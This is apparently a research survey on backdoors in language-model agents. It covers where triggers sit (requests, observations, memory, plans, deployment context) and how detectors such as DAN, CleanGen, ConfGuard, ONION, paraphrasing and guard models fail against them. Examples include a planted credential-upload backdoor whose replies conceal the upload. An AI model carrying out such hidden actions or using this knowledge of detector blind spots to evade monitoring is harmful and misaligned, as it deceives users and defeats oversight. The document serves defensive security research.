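# How trigger location determines which defenses can detect backdoors in language-model agents

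## Where a backdoor trigger can sit in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search or a shell command, and reads the result until it finishes the task. A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the agent misbehave when a particular trigger appears, such as a word, a phrase, a date or a file name. The agent behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor. A defender who does not know the trigger has to look for traces of it in what the agent reads and writes, and most defenses inspect only part of that material.

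### The agent loop

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, wrote the loop down in a form that makes its parts explicit. The user makes a request $q$. At step $i$ the agent writes a thought $t_i$, which is its reasoning text, and takes an action $a_i$. The action usually follows directly from the thought, so Yang and colleagues treat the two as one unit, $ta_i$. The tool or environment then returns an observation $o_i$:

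$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\, ta_{<i},\, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model's probability distribution over what to write next, and $\theta$ is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $O$ is the environment. $ta_{<i}$ and $o_{<i}$ are all earlier thoughts, actions and observations. The last unit, $ta_N$, contains the final answer. A trajectory is the full record of a run.

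Everything to the right of the bar can influence the next step, so a rule in the weights can respond to a word in $q$, a search result in $o_3$, or a sentence the agent wrote two steps earlier.

The formula leaves out long-term memory and the standing text that an operator's software places before the request, such as the date or the list of tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) includes both. It defines the trigger as a yes-or-no condition $T(x, e, m, h)$ on the current input $x$, the environment $e$, the memory $m$ and the harness $h$, which is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and permissions. The system behaves maliciously when $T = 1$. Under this definition, the trigger doesn't have to be a strange string of characters.

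### The rule, the trigger and the harm

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to act as a shopping agent that favors Adidas, and they tested two trigger locations. In one version, the trigger was the word "sneakers" in the user's request. The agent then added "Adidas" to its first search and chose only among Adidas products. In the other version, the agent searched as usual, and the trigger was the appearance of Adidas products in the results. The agent then bought Adidas even when another product suited the user better. Both versions favor the same brand, cause the same kind of harm and store the rule in the model's weights, so they differ only in where the trigger appears.

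Yang and colleagues (2024) tested each version on 100 requests. The strongest request backdoor succeeded every time and the strongest observation backdoor 78% of the time, and they concluded that a model learns to respond to a cue in an observation less easily than to one in a request. Observation triggers have looked stronger in later work. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a 99.1% success rate on a web-browsing benchmark with a trigger in a page element that human visitors cannot see, although it used different models and tasks.

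Discussions of these attacks often confuse three places: where the attacker plants the rule, where the trigger appears, and where the harm shows up. Matsuoka argues that the planted rule and the trigger are different objects, since a trigger shown to a system without the rule may do nothing. The distinction also matters for cleanup, because replacing the model leaves a poisoned memory store in place, and wiping the memory leaves a rule in the weights.

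*MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that is planted in one place and triggered from another. The attacker gets a poisoned entry into the agent's memory, where it stays dormant until a request containing the trigger retrieves it and starts the attack. The trigger is therefore in the request, even though the poisoned entry is in memory. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the backdoor rule is in the model's weights and memory carries the attack from one session to the next.

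A user who reads only the agent's replies may see no sign of the harm a backdoor causes. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained models to upload the user's credentials alongside the tool call the user wanted. None of the replies in their main test mentioned the upload. The unmodified model, given the same call and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies, so the training caused the omission.

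### Six trigger locations

A trigger location is the part of the agent's input or working record in which the trigger appears at run time. The examples below all use the shopping agent. Yang and colleagues built the ones with the trigger in the request or in an observation, and the others are illustrations.

| Trigger location | What would make the shopping agent favor the brand |
|---|---|
| User's request | The user asks for sneakers |
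| Deployment context | The system prompt gives a certain date or region |
| Observation | The brand appears in the search results |
| Memory | A note saved in an earlier session mentions running |
| The agent's own plan | The agent writes that it will compare prices |
| Several steps together | A request for sneakers, then a certain shop in the results, then a discount on a later page |

A trigger in the request can be the language or tone of the text rather than a particular word. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, installed backdoors that respond to requests in a given language, such as French or Arabic, or in a formal, bureaucratic tone. These triggers contain no specific suspicious token for a filter to detect.

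A trigger can sit in the deployment context, the standing text that describes where and when the agent runs, so nobody has to type anything unusual to activate it. Pallakonda and colleagues used the system date as the trigger. Their models made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests once the date reached 2026, and on at most 0.6% under earlier dates. Huang and colleagues did something similar with location and network-address fields.

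Attackers have more places to put a trigger in observations, because agents read a lot that their users never look at. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports tests on current coding agents in which the same trigger phrase reached the model either as a file name in a directory listing or as text inside a file. The tests paired each repository containing the trigger with a matched clean copy. They counted an attack as possible only in runs where the phrase reached the model, since an agent might not open the file containing it. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a single backdoor that activates on either a keyword in the instruction or a particular file in a directory.

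Memory is the trigger location only when the trigger itself arrives in a stored entry. The attack in *Stateful Agent Backdoors* starts from a string in the first user request, but the agent's later sessions do not contain that conversation. We can infer from this design that whatever advances the attack in those sessions comes from memory or from something new that the agent encounters. A check on the current request alone could therefore miss every stage after the first.

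The direct evidence for triggers in an agent's own plan comes from models that were not acting as tool-using agents. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies triggers that work even when they appear only in a model's intermediate reasoning and not in the user's question, such as an arithmetic operator, a single letter or a common word. The attacker writes the backdoor into the instruction template of a customized chatbot and does not change the model's weights. The paper tests five models on eight sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, and reports success rates above 93.8% on OpenAI's o1 in several of these domains. The attack should also work on agents, because an agent's earlier thoughts feed into its next step in the same way, as the term $ta_{<i}$ shows, but these experiments did not test that.

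Finally, the trigger can be split across several places. In *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025), the first cue is in the request and the rest must appear in later steps, in a fixed order. If an expected cue is missing, the agent rolls back and continues as a harmless agent would. A check that examines one message at a time covers at most one cue, and the same limit applies when fragments of a trigger are spread over many steps.

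### What the published taxonomies name

Yang and colleagues sorted agent backdoors into three types. Two are named for where the trigger is and the third, Thought-Attack, for where the harm shows, though later papers often cite all three as trigger locations. In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the request and the attack changes the final result. In an Observation-Attack, the request is untouched and the trigger is in something the environment returns, so the misbehavior can begin only after the agent's first step. In a Thought-Attack, the agent's intermediate steps change while its final output stays correct.

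In the experiment for the third type, Yang and colleagues trained an agent to call one particular translation tool whenever a user asked for a translation. The user got a correct translation, and the attacker got traffic through a chosen tool. The trigger was the user's request for a translation. Yet Boisvert and colleagues refer to "thought-level triggers" in Yang's scheme, and *AGENTQ* (2026) refers to "reasoning-stage triggers". The formula for this type may have encouraged the misreading, because it leaves $q$ unmarked, as if the request contained no trigger. Huang and colleagues, who include several of the Boisvert team's researchers, correctly place the trigger in requests or observations and the effect in final outputs or in intermediate thoughts and actions. A defender misled by the other two papers' labels would search the agent's reasoning for a trigger that is in the request.

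In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) divided attacks by how the trigger reaches the agent. In active activation, the attacker has access to the agent and types the trigger into its input. In passive activation, the attacker leaves the trigger in the environment, for instance as an invisible button on a web page or a product listing in a shop, and the agent comes across it during ordinary work. Both kinds of attack succeeded at least 85% of the time across three agent tasks.

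This division only loosely matches the location scheme. The "sneakers" trigger is in the request, but an attacker doesn't have to type it because ordinary shoppers do, without knowing it is a trigger, and a date trigger doesn't require anyone to deliver it.

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer scheme that sorts attacks by the stage of the agent's workflow they compromise: planning, memory or tool use. It files BadAgent under planning, although BadAgent's triggers sit in typed commands, web pages and product listings, so these categories do not give trigger locations either. In tests with a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted into later steps most often when it entered through memory (77.97% of attacks), less often through tools (60.28%) and least often through planning (43.58%). Agents copy plans, retrieved notes and tool results into the context for the next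 step, and the trigger can be copied with them. A check that does not cover the point of entry may therefore still be able to detect the trigger at a later step, though Feng and colleagues measured only persistence, not detection.

### Triggers and prompt injections

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that instructs it to do something its user did not ask for. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for any visiting agent to send its user's address to a stranger. This can work even on a model without a backdoor, because language models do not reliably separate the material they are reading from the instructions they are following. A backdoor trigger does not need to contain an instruction. The trigger could be the word "Adidas" in a list of search results, which an agent without the backdoor would treat as an ordinary brand name.

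Agent backdoors and indirect prompt injection are easy to confuse when both arrive in tool outputs. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) treats them as the same thing. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources, and their counts support the distinction. Of the 57 injection attacks they recorded, 52 took effect when the agent processed the attacker's content. All 19 backdoor attacks required a trigger match, though the reviewers acknowledge that this partly follows from how they define backdoor attacks.

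The same string can be both a prompt injection and a backdoor trigger, and Boisvert and colleagues measured how much each role contributes. In one of their scenarios, an attacker places an injection in the environment where a large "teacher" agent collects examples for training a smaller one. The smaller agent learns from the teacher's mistakes, and the injection string becomes its trigger. After this training, the string's success rate on the smaller agent rose from 17% to 100% on a tool-use benchmark and from 41% to 91.65% on a web benchmark. Injection alone explains the rates before training, and the planted association accounts for most of the increase.

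The distinction determines what a defender should search for. An injection detector looks for instructions in places that should contain only data, so there is no obvious reason it would flag a brand name, a date or a file name used as a trigger.

### What a check can see

A check can recognize an unknown trigger only if it reads the place where the trigger appears and the trigger looks unusual there. Otherwise, the defender has to detect the behavior the trigger causes or find the planted rule.

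Boisvert and colleagues provide a rough test of the second condition. They ran guard models, which are separate models that classify text or actions as safe or unsafe, over poisoned training data. One guard model, AprielGuard, flagged 3.19% of the poisoned web examples when the trigger was benign-looking text and 69.3% when it was an injection string, although it had access to the trigger in both cases. The difference was much smaller on the tool-use data, at 4.3% against 9.7%. The other three guard models flagged fewer than 8% of the poisoned web examples with either kind of trigger, so a string that would alarm a person may not be unusual to a given detector.

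Ordinary-looking triggers are harder to spot, and in the same experiments they were also easier to plant. With equal amounts of poisoned data, the success rate was 98.2% for a natural-language trigger and 8.4% for a random-looking one of the same length.

The system date is an extreme case because any filter can read it, but in 2026 it is the same in every deployment, harmless or not. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that cleaning the input cannot remove such a cue unless the defender already knows what it is. They instead used a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. It caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. However, every malicious call in the test was the same upload command, so the result shows that the monitor works across many conversations, but not how well it would detect other kinds of harm.

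The shopping agent is harder to catch by its behavior because buying Adidas sneakers is normal. In the test of the observation trigger, a model with no backdoor behaved as the attacker wanted in 9% of runs. Yang and colleagues also scored the agent's thoughts for anomalies, but this missed most of the attacked runs. When the cue is innocent and the purchase plausible, a single trajectory may contain nothing suspicious, so the defender has to compare many runs or examine the training data or the weights.

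## Anomaly scores on what the agent writes

An ordinary word used as a trigger may look harmless in the input, but the backdoor still has to change what the model writes. Some detectors therefore ignore the trigger and look for statistical oddities in the model's output, or in the internal numbers that produce it. This approach could cover every trigger location, because a trigger in a request, a search result or a memory entry does harm only by changing a later thought or action. Researchers have run few tests of these detectors on agents, and the results so far are poor.

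### How DAN computes its score

Chen, Yang and colleagues introduced DAN, a distance-based anomaly score, in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022). They built it for BERT, an older language model that they used to classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. The defender has a small set of texts known to be clean and a model that may contain a backdoor.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). DAN relies on triggered texts having hidden states far from those of clean texts in at least one layer.

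1. Run the clean texts through the model and record the hidden state $f_i(x)$ after each layer $i$. For each category $j$, compute the average $c_i^j$. Also compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, which describes how the numbers vary together.
2. For a new text, compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean texts rarely vary:

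$$M_i(x) = \min_j\,(f_i(x)-c_i^j)^\top\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(f_i(x)-c_i^j)$$

3. Put the layers on a common scale. Subtract the mean $\mu_i$ of the distances for a held-out group of clean texts, and divide by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
4. Take the largest result across all layers as the score: $S(x) = \max_i\,(M_i(x)-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$.
5. Set the threshold so that 5% of clean validation texts exceed it, and flag any new text that scores higher.

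Step 4 is needed because different attacks are detectable in different layers. Chen and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random clean one (50% is chance). For one attack, AUROC was 99.23% at the sixth of BERT's twelve layers and 51.79% at the last.

On short movie reviews, DAN missed an average of 0.51% of attacked texts across six attacks, with a false-positive rate (the share of clean texts flagged) of 6%. On longer reviews, it missed 3.12%. Its results on tweets varied more, and it missed 30.09% under one attack.

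### DAN on request and observation triggers

Yang and colleagues applied DAN to their backdoored shopping agent, scoring the agent's thoughts instead of whole texts. They computed the scores from either the hidden state of a thought's last token or the average hidden state over all its tokens. In one condition, the defender did not know when the trigger appeared and had to consider every thought. In the other, the defender knew the round in which it appeared and checked only the next thought. The ranges below cover both scoring methods.

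| Trigger location | Round known? | AUROC | Attacked samples accepted as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No | 74.35–74.38% | 95–96% |
| Request | Yes | 81.32–82.21% | 82.57–90.83% |
| Observation | No | 61.64–65.35% | 100% |
| Observation | Yes | 67.92–69.06% | 100% |

The last column uses a threshold that rejects 5% of clean validation samples. Flagging 5% of samples at random would accept 95% of attacked samples, so DAN did no better than random flagging on request triggers when the round was unknown. It did worse than random on observation triggers. An AUROC of 74% is compatible with this failure because AUROC averages over all thresholds. Attacked thoughts tended to score higher than typical clean thoughts, but rarely as high as the highest-scoring clean ones.

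Knowing which round to check raised AUROC by 7 to 8 points for request triggers and 4 to 6 points for observation triggers. Yang and colleagues call it impractical to assume the round is known, and DAN missed most attacks even with that knowledge, so finding the right thought is only part of the problem. They suggest that the anomaly gets lost because thoughts can take many forms and the attacker's target is only a short phrase within them. For example, a thought about buying Adidas sneakers looks much like any other thought about buying sneakers.

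This test covers one shopping task, one small model and two trigger locations. DAN also needs the model's hidden states, which customers who use a model only through a company's API normally cannot see.

### Did the backdoor fire in every attacked run?

The comparison between locations has a possible flaw. All the backdoors in the DAN test came from 50 poisoned training examples, and at that number the request backdoor fired more reliably than the observation backdoor. Yang and colleagues' installation tests show how the two developed as they added poisoned examples:

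| Poisoned examples | Request backdoor fired | Observation backdoor fired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The gap depends on the setup. With 50 poisoned examples and a wider range of products as triggers, the rates were 68% and 61%. When the training data also included general conversations, they were 99% and 64%.

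In 22% of the triggered observation runs, the agent may have shopped normally and left nothing for DAN to find. Counting those runs as attacked would make DAN look worse on observation triggers than it is. In the original tests, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by counting an attacked text only if the model gave it the category they were protecting, which was also the attacker's target. Yang and colleagues define a miss as a "poisoned" sample accepted as clean, and do not say that the backdoor must have fired. They cite Chen and colleagues for the measure, and the two papers share several authors, so they may have kept the condition without stating it. They also do not clearly state what they counted as a sample. The miss rates of 82.57% and 90.83% cannot be shares of 100 test runs, although both fit 109 items.

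We can estimate how much the flaw could matter. Suppose the dormant runs were counted, and DAN scored them no differently from clean runs, which gives them an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC for the runs that fired, $A_{\text{fired}}$, then follows from the reported figure:

$$A_{\text{reported}} = 0.78\,A_{\text{fired}} + 0.22 \times 0.5$$

This gives 65–70% when the round is unknown and 73–74% when it is known. Both are still below the figures for request triggers, but the gap shrinks from 9–13 points to about 5–9. With roughly 100 attacked and 100 clean samples, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the remaining gap could be partly due to chance.

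The flaw does not explain DAN's failure at the 5% threshold, where DAN accepted every attacked observation sample, including any in which the backdoor fired. The evidence that DAN fails for both trigger locations is therefore stronger than the evidence that observation triggers are harder for it to detect. A fairer comparison would use backdoors that fire equally often, such as the pair trained on 10 poisoned examples, and score only the runs in which they fired.

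### Comparing token probabilities with a second model

CleanGen looks at the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens and needs no hidden states. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, start from the observation that a backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen words much higher probability than other models do. They run a second "reference" model alongside the suspect one and compute a suspicion score for each token $x_t$:

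$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

If the score reaches 20, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. The reference model can be weaker, and can even contain a backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it.

CleanGen cut the success rates of five attacks on chat and instruction-following models from 20–77% to 3% or less. Generation took about 1.3 times as long. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that CleanGen, using a clean reference model, cut the success rates of three other attacks on Llama 2 to zero, one of them from 89.95%. These results are for models that only answer a prompt.

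The formula limits how high plausible actions can score. A probability cannot exceed 1, so $s_t$ cannot exceed $1/P^{\text{ref}}$, and a token to which the reference model assigns a probability above 5% cannot reach a score of 20. In the shopping test with observation triggers, an agent without a backdoor behaved as the attacker wanted in 9% of runs. If a reference model gave the Adidas choice a similar probability, the score could not exceed about 11. CleanGen should therefore work best when the attacker's text is out of place, as when a chatbot suddenly inserts malicious code.

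### BackdoorAgent's test of token probabilities

Feng and colleagues used BackdoorAgent, their framework built around the planning, memory and tool stages, to try this idea on agents. The framework simulates an attack by replacing only one stage with a compromised version. The tasks are question answering, coding, web use and simulated driving.

Feng and colleagues tested detection on three of the tasks, leaving out web use, by comparing the probabilities of tokens the attacker wanted with those of other tokens. The attacker's tokens were more probable on average, but the difference was small and inconsistent. They also built a detector that compares the agent's model with a reference model, and they describe its advantage over random guessing as "modest". They pooled the results across tasks and attacks, so the results don't show whether detection works better for one stage or trigger location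 than another. They also don't report how often attacks succeed when CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens, so they tested CleanGen's signal but not the full defense.

Feng and colleagues attribute the weak signal to the agent's workflow, in which malicious effects can come late and mix with harmless reasoning and tool outputs. Another possible explanation is the location of the poison. CleanGen assumes that an attacker has trained the suspect model on poisoned data and that the reference model has not been exposed to the same poison. Several BackdoorAgent attacks instead put the poison in retrieved documents or in the prompt. A reference model given the same context may be influenced in the same way, and the two probabilities would then rise together. Separate results for poisoned weights and poisoned context would show which explanation is right.

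BackdoorAgent reports persistence figures for a GPT-based model of 77.97% for memory, 60.28% for tools and 43.58% for planning, but these do not measure how often the trigger was copied into later steps. A defender therefore cannot use them to judge whether a later check would have another chance to detect the trigger. The paper does not define persistence separately, and the same three numbers appear in a later table as average attack success rates, meaning the share of triggered cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. They match the averages for two GPT models on three tasks, without web use.

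Even when read as success rates, these figures are a weak basis for ranking the stages. The planning figure comes from a single attack. The tool figure averages two attacks with success rates of about 88% and 33%. The memory figure depends on how much of the memory store the attacker controls. It was 53.06% at the lowest poisoning ratio tested, which is below the tool average, and 97.72% at the highest.

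### Looking for runs of very confident tokens

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no reference model. It exploits repetition in the poisoned training data. If 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the same malicious sentence, three passes over the data train the model on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example three times. The model then tends to reproduce the sentence with almost no uncertainty. ConfGuard flags an output when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

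The tests covered three models, five attacks and three datasets of questions or chat. On Llama 3.1 8B, ConfGuard caught an average of 97.00–99.43% of attacked outputs, depending on the dataset, with false-positive rates of 1.65–7.77%. It added less than 1% to the running time. False-positive rates were higher elsewhere, averaging 18.58% for the Qwen model on one dataset. Wang and colleagues counted an output as attacked only if it contained the attacker's full target text, so dormant backdoors did not affect the detection rates.

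The ConfGuard paper mentions harmful agent actions as a motivation, and its main target text is a shell command of the kind used against agents, but it does not test ConfGuard on an agent. Feng and colleagues cite ConfGuard as related work for their probability test but do not describe searching for runs of confident tokens.

ConfGuard should suit an agent backdoor that always issues the same command, wherever the trigger appears. It should work less well when the malicious action varies, as when a shopping agent buys whichever Adidas product is on the page. Agents also write a lot of predictable text, such as tool-call formatting, file paths and copied product names, which could produce long sequences of high-confidence tokens without any attack. False alarms also become more likely as an agent's run gets longer. On the chat dataset, Llama's outputs of at most 50 tokens triggered a false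 alarm 5.27% of the time. If an agent wrote ten such outputs and the errors were independent, about 42% of clean runs would contain at least one false alarm.

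## Filtering the user's request

A request filter checks or rewrites the user's message before the agent reads it. It doesn't need the model's weights or hidden states, so a customer who uses a model only through an API can run one. Most of these filters come from work on text classifiers and chatbots. They catch triggers that look out of place, but they often miss triggers made of words an ordinary user would type.

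### Deleting words that do not fit

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Fluent text has low perplexity, and a stray string of letters raises it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used this to look for triggers one word at a time:

1. Compute the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.
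2. Delete word $i$ and compute the perplexity $p_i$ of the remaining text.
3. Give the word a suspicion score $f_i = p_0 - p_i$. A large positive score means that the text is more fluent without the word.
4. Delete every word that scores above a threshold, and pass the rest to the model.

For example, deleting the trigger "cf" from "I really love cf this 3D movie" restores a normal sentence. Qi and colleagues used clean texts to set the threshold as low as they could without hurting the model's accuracy.

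In tests on two older types of text classifier, with five attacks and three datasets, ONION cut attack success by an average of 56 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on clean texts by about 1 point.

ONION worked against common trigger words as well as rare ones. It reduced attack success by an average of 65 points when the trigger was a common word and 49 points when it was a rare one, over nine tests each. The attacks inserted these words at random positions, so even common words were out of place. When the trigger was a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", ONION reduced attack success by only 22 to 63 points, probably because each word in the sentence fits the words next to it.

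ONION also deletes harmless words. In a test on movie reviews, it removed at least one word from about 29% of the clean texts, and most of the deleted words were rare. Losing a word seldom changes whether a review sounds positive. But users' requests to an agent contain many rare strings, such as file names and product codes, and deleting one could make the agent open the wrong file.

### Triggers that belong in the request

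*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* describes tests on three agents whose triggers are part of normal requests. The trigger is ".txt" for an agent that manages files, "update" for one that runs a database, and "sneaker" for one that shops. The researchers used GPT-2 to rank the words in the requests by ONION's suspicion score, with index 0 for the most suspicious word. The nonsense trigger "cf" had an average index of 0, while natural triggers such as ".txt" and "update" averaged 20.9 ± 11.2.

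On average, then, a filter would have to delete about 21 other words before it reached a natural trigger, which would leave few requests usable. The test measured only the ranking, not the attack success rate with ONION running. Deleting the trigger would also damage the task, since a request to update a record makes little sense without the word "update".

A simpler filter computes the perplexity of the whole request and rejects anything above a threshold. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested one against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Earlier work had found that nearly 90% of the machine-generated strings from one jailbreak method had perplexities above 1,000. Pratap and colleagues instead used jailbreaks written in fluent language, and the filter flagged none of 3,000 test records.

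Those records came from a pool of only 100 prompts, none of which contained a backdoor trigger. The result is still relevant to backdoors because the filter scores only how predictable the text is, not what it will make the model do.

Ordinary words also make reliable triggers. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) used combinations of one to five everyday terms from fields such as livestreaming and medical care as triggers. The backdoor activated in over 94% of triggered requests with every model tested, and longer combinations were more reliable.

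### Rewriting the request

Paraphrasing rewords the user's message before the agent acts on it. This should disable a trigger that depends on exact wording, provided that the paraphrase changes that wording and the backdoor does not respond to the new version.

The same three agents were tested with two versions of each backdoor. The malicious step appeared only in the agent's action in one version, and also in its thought in the other. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded after rewriting, as a range across GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

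| Agent and trigger | Malicious step in action only | Malicious step in thought and action |
|---|---|---|
| Files, ".txt" | 80–90% | 46–58% |
| Database, "update" | 97–99% | 97–99% |
| Shopping, "sneaker" | 89–98% | 84–97% |

The rate was 61.2% with the newer GPT-4o on the file tasks. The paper's explanation is that these triggers often express what the user wants, so a rewrite cannot remove them without changing the request.

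The comparison lists no success rates without a defense, so the lower rates for the file agent do not necessarily mean that rewriting worked. Both versions of that backdoor used the same trigger, yet their rates differ by at least 22 points. One version may have activated less reliably.

The database result also has two possible explanations. The rewrites may have kept the word "update", even though it has close substitutes such as "change", or the backdoor may have responded to the word's meaning. Checking the rewritten requests for "update" would help show which explanation is right. The backdoored agent also rewrote the requests itself, and using a separate, clean model would make the test fairer.

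Paraphrasing is better suited to triggers that depend on how a message is written. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) describes earlier work in which translating a text into another language and back removed many triggers based on sentence structure. Rewriting every request in plain English should likewise remove a trigger such as the use of French or a bureaucratic tone, though this is an inference, since the earlier work did not involve agents.

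### Agent Security Bench's plan-of-thought backdoor

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested paraphrasing as a defense against a backdoor that requires no training. The attacker plants the backdoor in the system prompt through example plans that include a malicious step. The trigger appears in the user's request and is either a symbol, such as a smiley, or an unusual phrase.

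Zhang and colleagues tried two defenses, paraphrasing and shuffling. Only paraphrasing changes the request, so only it is a request filter. Shuffling reorders the steps in the example plans. The table shows attack success rates for four of the 13 models and the average for all 13.

| Model | No defense | Paraphrasing | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.75% | 98.50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.50% | 62.75% | 39.75% |
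| Gemma 2 27B | 54.50% | 23.25% | 59.50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.50% | 13.75% | 93.50% |
| Average of 13 models | 42.12% | 29.06% | 44.37% |

Paraphrasing helped on average but left GPT-4o highly vulnerable. The averages also include models that could barely complete the tasks. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, completed none of the ordinary tasks, so its 4.75% attack success rate without a defense is not evidence that it resists attacks.

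Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing fails because the rewritten trigger keeps its meaning. This is plausible for a phrase but less so for a smiley, which a rewrite could easily drop. They report defense results by model, not by trigger, so it is unclear which kind of trigger survived paraphrasing. An ONION-style perplexity filter might catch the symbols, but the benchmark applies perplexity detection only to memory entries.

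The benchmark also includes dynamic prompt rewriting, which revises a request to fit predefined goals such as security and relevance to the task. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on direct prompt injections, where the attacker adds an explicit instruction to the request. Rewriting reduced average attack success from 78.38% to 44.45%, while paraphrasing reduced it to 56.87%. With GPT-4o, both defenses made the attack slightly more successful.

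Rewriting requests can also make agents worse at normal tasks. Without any attack, GPT-4o mini completed 50% of its tasks with the original requests, 36.50% after paraphrasing and 29.70% after dynamic rewriting. The average loss across all 13 models was much smaller, at about 2 percentage points for paraphrasing and 3 for dynamic rewriting.

### Classifying and probing the request

A guard model can also screen the request. Most guard models look for harmful content, and a request for white sneakers contains none, so they probably won't flag it. Boisvert and colleagues ran guard models on poisoned web examples, and the models similarly missed most of those with benign-looking triggers.

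*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes a guard model prompted to search each request for known trigger candidates, including text with a similar meaning, and to ignore whether the request is harmful. This could catch a reworded trigger, but the guard needs a list of candidates first.

Even a correct list may not be enough. If it contained "sneakers", the guard would flag every request for sneakers, nearly all of them from honest customers. Wang and colleagues, who developed ConfGuard, distinguish between backdoors that an attacker triggers and backdoors that users trigger without knowing it. Blocking the request is a reasonable response to an attacker, but when ordinary users supply the trigger, it means refusing normal work, so replacing the model makes more sense.

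*Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a filter that joins the user's request to a harmful question the model normally refuses. If the model no longer refuses, this suggests that the request contains a trigger. In one example, a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B refused the question on its own and when it was joined to a harmless or harmful request without the trigger word, but complied when the request contained the trigger word.

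This approach could in principle detect a trigger that is an ordinary word, because it does not rely on the trigger looking unusual. However, it only detects backdoors that switch off refusals. A backdoor that only steers shoppers toward Adidas would probably leave the refusal in place and pass the test.

### Which triggers reach the filter

Suppose a shopper asks for "white sneakers under $60" and the word "sneakers" triggers the backdoor. All three filters would process the word, but it fits the request too naturally to stand out. ONION should give it a low suspicion score because deleting it makes the request less fluent. A paraphraser might change it to "trainers" or keep it as the clearest word. A guard model would receive what looks like an ordinary shopping request.

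If the backdoor responds to Adidas products in the search results, a request filter cannot detect the trigger because it runs before the agent's first search. Even a perfect request filter would leave this attack's success rate unchanged. The same applies to a trigger that first appears in the agent's own plan.

A request filter could interrupt some attacks that involve several locations. MemPoison and Chain-of-Trigger, for example, depend on a cue in the request. Judging from their designs, removing that cue should stop either attack, but the filter would have to recognize it first.

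Deployment context is available before the agent starts, but the operator's software usually puts it in the system prompt, where a filter that receives only the user's message cannot check it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for instance, a location or network-address trigger changed one field of the system prompt while the user's request stayed ordinary.

With the full system prompt, the filter would have access to any triggers there, but detecting or removing them could still be difficult. A location field always contains a place, so the trigger city may look as ordinary as any other, and a paraphraser cannot change the date without giving the agent false information. An operator could leave out fields that the task does not need, which should disable triggers that depend on them, but a travel-booking agent needs the date and often the user's location.

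## Screening and isolating tool outputs

A request filter runs before the agent calls any tools, so a defense against triggers in tool outputs has to act between the tool and the model. Screening checks each output before the agent reads it, and removes suspicious text or stops the run. Isolation uses two models. One plans the task without reading any tool output, and the other reads the outputs but cannot call tools. Researchers designed both defenses to stop prompt injections, and most published tests use injections against models without a backdoor.

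### Removing injected instructions

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary chat model as a "guardrail" that checks each tool output for an injected prompt. If the guardrail model finds one, it copies out the injected text. A short program then finds that text in the tool output, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it. The agent receives the rest and continues its task.

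The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while an attacker plants injections in the data they read. Shi and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-4.1 and counted an attack as successful if any of four styles of injection worked. The attack success rate was 54.53% without a defense and zero when GPT-4.1 also served as the guardrail model. The guardrail missed 0.13% of the contaminated tool outputs and flagged 0.56% of the clean ones.

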